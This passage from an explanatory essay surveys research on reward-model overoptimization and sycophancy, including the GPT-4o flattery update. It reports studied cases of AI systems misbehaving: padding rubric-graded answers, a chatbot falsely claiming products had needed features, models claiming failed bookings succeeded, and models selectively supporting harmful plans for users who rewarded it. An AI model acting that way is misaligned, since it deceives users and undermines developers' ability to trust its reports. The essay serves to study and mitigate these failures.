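| Comparisons | Divergence beyond which data are the limit | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 15.6 | 5.6σ |

Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling by only about 0.4σ, because very good answers are very rare. About one answer in ten million is at least 5.2σ above average, and about one in ninety million is at least 5.6σ above.

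Aouad and colleagues also show that developers can reach at least about 70% of the ceiling by comparing every pair in a set of answers, provided both the data and the divergence budget are large. With 300,000 comparisons, for example, developers could compare every pair among 774 answers. That reveals the complete ranking, and the best of 774 random answers is on average about 3.2σ above the mean. The same guarantee holds when labels contain Bradley-Terry noise, though it may require more data.

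### A plateau and not a decline

The theorem limits what the best possible policy can gain. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further divergence neither raises nor lowers that limit, since a policy can leave the extra budget unused. The theorem therefore implies a plateau rather than the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' construction gives every answer outside the data exactly the average score, so optimizing it does not favor any of them over a good answer in the data. A neural network is not constrained in this way. It may give some unseen answers very high scores, and a strong enough optimizer will find them. In this simplified model such answers are average, so choosing them would only lose the gain over an average answer. In reality they may be much worse than average, because the high score can come from an odd feature of the answer.

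The ceiling on data also assumes that rewards are unrelated across answers, which matters even more because it rules out extrapolation. Reward models are useful because similar answers tend to have similar quality, so comparing two answers gives information about thousands of others. If utility were known to be linear in length, for instance, the limit from M would not apply, but the limit from K still would, because its proof doesn't need independence.

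### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much larger than the one Gao and colleagues had used. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data sets of different sizes, the smallest containing 600 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any number of samples.

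For each size of proxy, they fitted four formulas to the results from ten data sets. Each formula had the form a + b × f(M), with a and b free. These are the shares of variation that three of the formulas explained for the smallest proxy under best-of-n:

| Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| With noise | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% |

A linear function of M fitted worst. The results also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning. They clearly show that returns to data diminish steeply, but they hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. The predicted formula fitted slightly better for the larger proxies, and significantly so with noiseless labels. For the small proxy with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better.

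The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range, and even a thousand times more data would not separate them much. If going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raised the gold reward by 1 point, going on to 300 million would add about 0.85 points under √(log M) and 1.1 under log M.

Because a and b are free, the fits test the shape of the growth but not the height of the ceiling. The theorem's numbers don't transfer directly to the experiment. With 8,192 samples the divergence is at most about 8, so if p were 1, data would stop being the limit after about 1,500 comparisons, but the gold reward kept growing far beyond that. The test prompts were also new, so none of their answers had appeared in the comparisons, and the proxies would have gained nothing if rewards were unrelated across prompts. Aouad and colleagues interpret p as a rough measure of how well comparisons generalize from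 one prompt to another. This makes the formula a useful summary, but it doesn't explain the generalization.

Two features of the design also limit what the results mean in practice. The researchers enlarged the data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the benefit of more comparisons cannot be separated from the benefit of more varied prompts. They also used the gold model to find the best number of samples for each proxy. A developer without a gold model would not know how many samples to use, and could get worse results than those reported.

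### Checklists that a model learns to satisfy

Overoptimization also occurs when the reward comes from a checklist. In rubric-based training, an AI judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters this way on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to questions from separate benchmarks. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, too much to use for every training answer.

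For the largest model, the two judges' scores first rose together. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score then peaked at 31% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, the model earned about 95% or more of the available reward on its training questions in both subjects.

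Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". They argue that if this judge were always too strict by the same amount, that could not explain why its scores fell while the other judge's scores rose. That is right, but errors that grew as the answers changed could explain it. The answers suggest that the decline was real. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions reached the length limit. However, both judges used the same benchmark criteria, so neither score would reveal a fault that the criteria omit.

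The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of each checklist at every training step, so the model can't count on any one criterion earning a reward. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The peak scores hardly changed, so the method mainly slowed the decline. Dropping similarly worded criteria together worked even better, because when they are dropped separately, a near-duplicate often stays in and rewards the same trick. Almost all these figures come from a single training run per setting, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

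### When success and failure rise together

The stronger judge's score eventually fell, which at least gave a warning. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the usual measure of quality keeps improving. They trained simulated robot arms to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a learned reward model that scores camera images against the instruction. They used the simulator's record of which drawers had moved in place of a gold model.

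| Training reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Simulator's record of task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise by 10 points and concluded that the reward worked. The same pattern appeared with a second reward model and on a physical robot, where training against Robometer raised the success rate from 11% to 18% and wrong-drawer failures from 8% to 24%.

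The reason is that most failures achieved very little and so scored low. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, but the average over all attempts was only 0.32. As in the example with answer length, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each behaviour by e^(reward/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose τ is 0.5 and, for simplicity, that every attempt receives the average score for its type. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the other failures shrink from 69% to 47%. Robometer doesn't have to score wrong-drawer attempts above successes for this to happen, because gentle optimization makes any type of behaviour that scores above the average more common.

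Ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem for a similar reason. Robometer scored a success higher than a failure about 85% of the time, but when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most pairs in the test contained an easy failure.

If wrong-drawer attempts get the highest scores, stronger optimization also makes successes less likely. Luo and colleagues saw this in a restricted version of the task, where the success rate fell as it does in ordinary overoptimization. The same mechanism, at different strengths, can therefore make the success rate rise or fall.

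The explanation allows predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy chose cubes by position, so it sometimes stacked the target and sometimes the decoy. The researchers compared Robometer's average scores for the two kinds of stack and predicted that decoy stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

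This check requires someone to label a few hundred of the initial policy's attempts, and to know which kind of failure to look for. Luo and colleagues also changed the reward to correct the failure they had found. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. On the drawer task, success then rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 2, about the same as when they trained on the simulator's own record.

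## Staying close to the data and choosing cautiously

Luo and colleagues could correct their robot's reward because they knew which mistake it encouraged. Developers often don't know where a learned reward is wrong, but they can still limit the damage by keeping the model near the answers that people compared, or by giving less weight to scores based on few comparisons.

### Three options, two of them rarely compared

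*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on a choice among three options. The second option has an average reward of 1.5, and the other two have 1. The policy that generates the data picks the three with probabilities 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. If it picks both sides of each comparison independently, about 86% of comparisons match the second option against itself. Only about 7% compare the first and second options, and about 6% compare the second and third.

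Suppose people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, using these average rewards. The first option then beats the second 38% of the time, but it has a 25% chance of winning at least four of its seven comparisons. The third has a 15% chance of winning at least four of its six. In about 36% of data sets, one of the worse options gets the highest score. With 1,000 comparisons, this risk falls to about 3%. But a language model can write so many answers that most have few comparisons or none. If there were 20 options like the first, each with seven comparisons, at least one would outscore the best option 99.7% of the time.

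DPO makes the same mistake without calculating a separate score. If the first option wins four of seven comparisons, the best-fitting model multiplies the reference policy's odds of picking the first option over the second by (4/3)^(1/τ), where τ sets how strongly divergence from the reference policy is penalized. With τ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 315, so a reference policy that picked the second option 23 times as often as the first would become a model that picks the first 14 times as often as the second. In the experiment, DPO did worse than two more cautious methods.

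### How PEPO chooses

One of the cautious methods is PEPO, which Barla and colleagues designed. It works in four steps:

1. Split the comparisons into several groups that don't overlap.
2. Train one copy of the language model on each group, using a version of DPO that shrinks the estimated gap between winner and loser, especially for pairs with little data. The copies share most of their parameters, so they need little extra memory.
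3. Put the copies' implied scores on a common scale, and give each answer the lowest of its scores.
4. To answer a user, draw an answer from one copy. Reject it with a probability that depends on how much less likely the most sceptical copy is to give it, and draw again after each rejection.

With three copies, the seven comparisons between the first and second options split into groups of three, two and two. The first option comes out clearly ahead only if it wins a majority in every group. Even without the shrinking in step 2, the chance that either of the worse options does this is about 1%, compared with 36% for the standard fit.

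The same caution can mean missing a good option. Suppose the first option were better and beat the second 62% of the time. With seven comparisons, the standard fit would rank the first option higher 75% of the time, but the three copies would agree on that ranking only about 10% of the time. The experiment doesn't show this drawback, because its best option is also the one with the most data.

The other cautious method, χ²PO, penalizes answers that are rare under the reference policy. This worked when the reference policy had also generated the data. Barla and colleagues then changed the reference policy to pick the third option 99.95% of the time, without changing the data. χ²PO discounted the second option's high score, although most of the data concerned that option, and chose a worse one. PEPO still found the best option once there were enough comparisons. Staying close to a reference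 policy is therefore cautious only if that policy resembles the one that generated the compared answers. Developers often train on answers from other companies' models, so the two policies can easily differ.

With such data, PEPO's answers beat the initial model's 76% of the time for a Llama model and 87% for a Mistral model, according to an automated evaluation. χ²PO's answers won 71% and 83% of the time. Each figure comes from the method's best point in training, which a developer could identify only by measuring win rates during training.

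### Coverage

The theory behind these methods uses a measure of coverage, meaning how well the compared options include those that the optimizer may choose. For a policy π and a data-generating policy π_data, the coefficient is

C = the sum over all options of π(option)² / π_data(option)

A policy that always picks the second option has C = 1/0.93, or about 1.08, and one that always picks the third has C = 1/0.03, or about 33. A lower C means better coverage. Barla and colleagues proved that PEPO's shortfall against any policy is at most proportional to √(C/N), where N is the number of comparisons and C is that policy's own coefficient. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the coefficient of the worst-covered policy, which is about 33 here. PEPO's bound also grows with the number of possible answers, so it gives no useful figure for a language model.

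An answer can have good coverage even if nobody ever compared it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. With invented labels for the features, the four possible answers are:

| Answer | True reward |
|---|---|
| Fabricated citation and a summary | −0.9 |
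| Fabricated citation only | −1 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Summary only | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between the first two answers, so they measure the value of a summary very precisely. The remaining comparison, between the second answer and the third, is the only evidence about fabricated citations. People choose the answer with the fabricated citation 27% of the time. When they do, the best fit gives fabricated citations a positive weight, and maximizing the learned reward leads to an answer at least 1 point worse than the best one. Further comparisons between the first two answers make the learned reward better at predicting those comparisons but never correct this error.

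Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method considers every set of weights that fits the data reasonably well. It scores each answer by the lowest reward that any of these weights gives it, relative to a baseline such as the plain answer, and picks the answer with the highest score. A single comparison leaves a wide range of possible weights for fabricated citations, so answers containing them score very low. The summary-only answer scores well once there are enough comparisons, because the data measure the one feature that separates it from the plain answer. With n comparisons, the method's expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

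This success depends on the assumption that the values of different features add up. If people liked summaries only in answers with fabricated citations, the measurement would be precise but of the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks, for which developers need approximations.

### More samples from an imperfect score

Coverage also limits best-of-n sampling. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the learned score has an average squared error of ε² on answers from the reference policy. This average can be small even when the errors on rare answers are large. If ε is 0.1, the score could overrate by a full point an answer that the reference policy writes 1% of the time, provided it is exact everywhere else. A sample of 100 answers includes that answer 63% of the time,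 and best-of-n then picks it if its inflated score is the highest.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues proved that the shortfall against a policy with coverage C is at most a constant multiple of

C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

As n grows, the first term falls because more draws are more likely to include a good answer, but the second rises because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. Even with the ideal n, the shortfall of best-of-n can be about ε^(2/3) when coverage is good, while the best possible method achieves about ε. Ignoring constants, an error of ε = 0.001 would produce a shortfall of 0.01 with best-of-n and 0.001 with the best method.

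Their alternative raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an answer can become at most about 11 times as likely as before, while a KL penalty with the same weight allows a factor of up to about 22,000. The method therefore can't give a very rare answer much probability, and drawing more samples doesn't weaken its guarantee.

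Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 samples from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. These are the changes in accuracy relative to a single answer:

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

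The cautious method helped most with the weakest reward model and made no clear difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours it, because the researchers tuned its penalty but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

A KL penalty limits how far a model moves on average, but a model can sometimes gain a very high score while hardly moving. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this is possible whenever the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

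For example, suppose the average score is zero and the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Training could raise the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. This would add at least 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence from the original distribution of only about 0.15. Raising the chance of a score above a million to 1 in 100,000 would also add at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t), making scores above 1,000 happen 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 10.

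If true quality has a light tail, a very small divergence from the reference policy can barely improve it. The 10 points must then be almost entirely error, and the answers are on average no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They don't claim that training must produce such a policy, since other policies can also score highly under the same penalty.

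They also proved that if the errors have a light tail and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. This can fail if the errors depend on quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exact except for answers within 1 point of average quality, where its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from answers of near-average quality, so selecting strongly on the score brings average quality back to where it started.

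Tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that would get an extreme score from one of them, Starling 7B. If a language model gave their highest-scoring text 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out worse cases. Because overoptimization occurs despite the apparently light tails, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent in practice.

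Developers can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but the cap can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent. With capped rewards, it would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming enormous.

### Early stopping and ensembles

Developers could also stop training before quality falls, if they knew when that was. Barla and colleagues found that, for DPO, how well the model predicts comparisons it did not train on is a poor guide to when to stop. The point in training with the best predictions was not the one with the highest win rate. The win rate depends on what the model now writes, but the predictions are about answers already in the data.

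Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers that they score differently. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same comparisons, with different random starting points and data orders. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A larger reward model served as the gold standard, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

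In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score did not decline under the two cautious combinations, but it did under the plain average when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious combinations reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate it, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

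Ensembles can also require fairly little compute. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single reward model with three output layers reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

But an ensemble detects only errors that its members don't share. Coste and colleagues' five models started from the same language model and saw the same data. If longer answers won every comparison, all five might extrapolate and agree in preferring a 10,000-word answer. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in the subtitle of their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

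### Fresh comparisons

A cautious planner can avoid a false maximum but still not know where the true one is. In the answer-length example, a cautious developer would stay near 300 words whether people's preference peaked at 400 or kept rising. To find out which, the developer would need comparisons of longer answers.

Comparing the model's latest answers after each round of training is an efficient way to correct scores that are too high, because the trained model produces the overrated answers. If the first of the three options got the highest score by winning four of seven comparisons, 100 new comparisons with the second would leave it ahead less than 1% of the time. But the new answers need to be compared with suitable alternatives. If the model always gave the first option, the developers would learn nothing by comparing its answers only with each other.

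Underrated answers are harder to correct because the trained model rarely writes them. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pairs whose difference in features the existing data cover least. In their example, the developers would ask more people to compare the plain answer with the one that has only a fabricated citation. This approach is the opposite of pessimism because it treats uncertainty as a reason to investigate an option. Developers can combine the two by exploring while they collect comparisons and choosing cautiously when they release the model.

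New comparisons help only as long as people can judge the answers. Doubling the answer length five times would take developers from 300 words to 9,600, but reading two answers of that length takes more than an hour, and a tired reader may miss important mistakes. If an agent hides failed installations, more comparisons of its logs will only confirm that hiding the failures looks better. And if someone's trade-offs fit no utility function, like the record owner's, a planner that gathers comparisons at each new bundle could go around the loop indefinitely.

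## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

People can also misjudge an answer because its effects come later. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model that ran in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the incident. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates:

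- On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began the rollout, which it completed the next day.
- By Sunday, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the problem.
- On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The model did more than pay compliments. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

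### A new reward signal

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

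For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one. Adding thumbs ratings shifts the scores 0.3 points in favour of the flattering answer, and another change shifts them 0.2 points the same way. The candid answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

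The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users rate flattery highly when they first read it, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and also do better in the test. The same problem arises when a proxy reward model is checked against a gold reward model that shares its errors.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback.

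### Thumbs ratings and comparisons

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so unlike a pairwise comparison, it doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a different one. Users also choose which answers to rate. In its account of the update, OpenAI describes side-by-side preferences as a way of testing models and doesn't list them among the changes to training.

The incident is still a good example of feedback that is local in time. A user can rate encouragement within seconds, but may not discover for weeks whether acting on it was a mistake. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But because the update combined several changes, we can't tell from the incident how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Measuring the effect of timing would require comparing models that differ only in when people judged their answers.

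### Judging advice after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained models that differed in this way. In their main task, a chatbot advises a shopper who must choose among three products or buy nothing. The shopper needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot can see which products have it.

A larger language model played the shopper. It used two versions of the service, decided what to buy each time, and picked the version it preferred. In the standard method, it made this choice at the end of the conversation, while in the hindsight method it was first told whether the product it had bought met the shopper's needs. Training on each task used 10,000 such comparisons.

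They also measured how good each decision really was. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Hindsight removes the reward for such claims, because a false claim raises the shopper's expectations but doesn't change the outcome the shopper sees before judging. The simulated outcomes needn't be perfectly accurate, as long as their errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

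The researchers then asked 200 people to use the finished models in 10 shopping scenarios, with half the people using each model:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

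The first row shows the ratings a developer would see in an A/B test that asked users to rate the chat when it ended. The two models look equally good, since a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The difference in true utility is far too large to be due to chance.

This is much clearer evidence about timing than the ChatGPT incident, and it uses actual comparisons. But the training feedback came from a simulated shopper, and the outcome was a single fact that anyone could check. Training on shopping also had little effect on sycophancy in general. On a separate test, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the model trained on hindsight scored 0.667.

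### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs ratings from simulated users, a signal closer to the one OpenAI had added. The models had already received safety training and at first behaved well almost all the time. After a few rounds, they had learned to endorse extreme political views, support users' harmful plans, and claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The false booking claims worked because users couldn't see the booking attempts, as in the earlier cases of partly observed behaviour.

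In one setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful support. The model learned to recognise them from context and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Such a change would barely affect averages over all users, and standard sycophancy tests often showed no change either. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and did not test real users, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does.

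### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, partly on a score for sycophancy, and the model's system card reports significant progress in "minimizing sycophancy". An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o but still had substantial problems. It also found that one model's behaviour, accessed through the same developer interface, reversed completely within two months.

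Evidence on whether sycophancy is growing across the industry is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague repeated the original prompts from 50 published findings about language models' behaviour on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three weaknesses that had grown, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian article *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*.

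Models also differ widely in how sycophantic they are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) uses 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement and counts only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. The rates for 14 models ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This fits OpenAI's observation that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse.

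The wording of a test can even decide whether newer models look better. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices with two defensible options, such as a name for a cat. The panel included models released up to early October 2026. Compared with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", agreement changed as follows:

| What the user adds | Average change in agreement |
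|---|---|
| "…, right?" | −7 points |
| "…, maybe?" | +20 points |
| "I've settled on Luna." | +24 points |

Newer models resisted "right?" more than older ones in five of six model families. Among OpenAI's models, adding "right?" raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement by 4 points and lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's by 28. But 105 of the 106 models agreed more when the user stated a choice. GPT-5.6-Luna's agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 with "I've settled on Luna." Parikh warns that if developers have trained against one way of asking, a fixed test could "read as cured" while the models still give way to other wordings.

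ChatGPT has become less sycophantic since April 2025, and the best models almost never agree inappropriately on the test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. But there is no good evidence that the problem has shrunk across the industry.

### Would better raters solve it?

One reply is that OpenAI simply used the wrong feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at whether people prefer agreeable answers in three sets of human comparisons:

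| Data | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining pairs, both answers were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Choosing raters carefully may therefore help, but the data sets also contain different questions and answers, so the raters may not explain the whole difference.

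Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the idea that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. But a weak preference can still have a large effect after optimization. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won about 1.4 times as often as it lost, a Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.35. If agreeableness were all that mattered, a KL penalty with τ = 0.1 would let the odds of an agreeable answer rise 35-fold, taking a model from agreeing half the time to agreeing 97% of the time. The researchers didn't train models on these comparisons, so they didn't test whether this happens.

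Evidence from open models suggests that sycophancy often arises before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of small models. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

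Other measurements suggest a different source for the problem. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models before any such fine-tuning rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every fine-tuned model they tested did. In one of the models that Parikh tested, DPO more than doubled the effect of a stated choice, from 19 points to 42. Better raters would not change what a model learns before preference training. But these results don't rule out the thumbs ratings as a cause in OpenAI's case, because none of the studies tested that signal.

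Experts can improve a model's handling of a well-defined problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesired responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. That result concerns distress rather than flattery. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's experts sensed that something was off, but the company gave more weight to users' ratings.

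### Later feedback and written principles

The shopping experiment supports waiting for consequences before asking for feedback. Users may dislike extreme flattery even in the short term. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and donations. They found a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot also favoured arguments for whatever a person was leaning towards, yet talking to it moved choices away from those leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The useful information in its advice probably outweighed the flattery.

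Delayed feedback may work less well for advice about personal conflicts. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, people who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were in the right. Their willingness to apologise or help resolve the conflict fell by 10–28%, according to The Decoder. They still rated the sycophantic models as more trustworthy, according to a summary on daily.dev. Someone persuaded that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault may be just as pleased with the advice a month later. Delayed feedback works best when the outcome exposes bad advice regardless of what the person believes, as a missing 8K screen does.

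OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update went wrong, but no release test checked for it. Williams and colleagues tried using an AI judge with written principles to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it could also produce subtler manipulation. For example, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

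Training a model on principles can also encourage flattery if the scoring guide is badly written. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write guides for 20 admirable-sounding values. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model against each guide, and against another that prioritised the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the guides for the admirable-sounding values and 36.9% with the guides for their opposites. After 10 steps, the gap was 0.3 points. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this problem, and 20 randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions.

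## Maximizing a fixed goal over a very large set of outcomes

A scoring guide that rewards social harmony works in most conversations but fails when harmony conflicts with the facts. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, argues that moral systems have the same weakness. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But with unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer might have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stones.

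Alexander compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. People learn moral concepts from cases where the systems agree, which correspond to the shared stretch of track, so you can't tell from those cases which system they have learned.

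The same happens with simpler concepts, such as happiness. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But Scandinavian countries rank first if researchers ask people to rate their lives, Latin American countries if they ask about positive emotions, and African countries if they ask about meaning.

The essay's title refers to a milder effect. Arm strength and grip strength are correlated, but the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. Suppose both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. Among a million people, the strongest arm is about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and that person's grip is, on average, about 4.4 standard deviations above. Only a handful of people would have a stronger grip. Alexander notes that moral systems diverge much more than this, because the believer would find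 the universe of rats abominable, not just second best.

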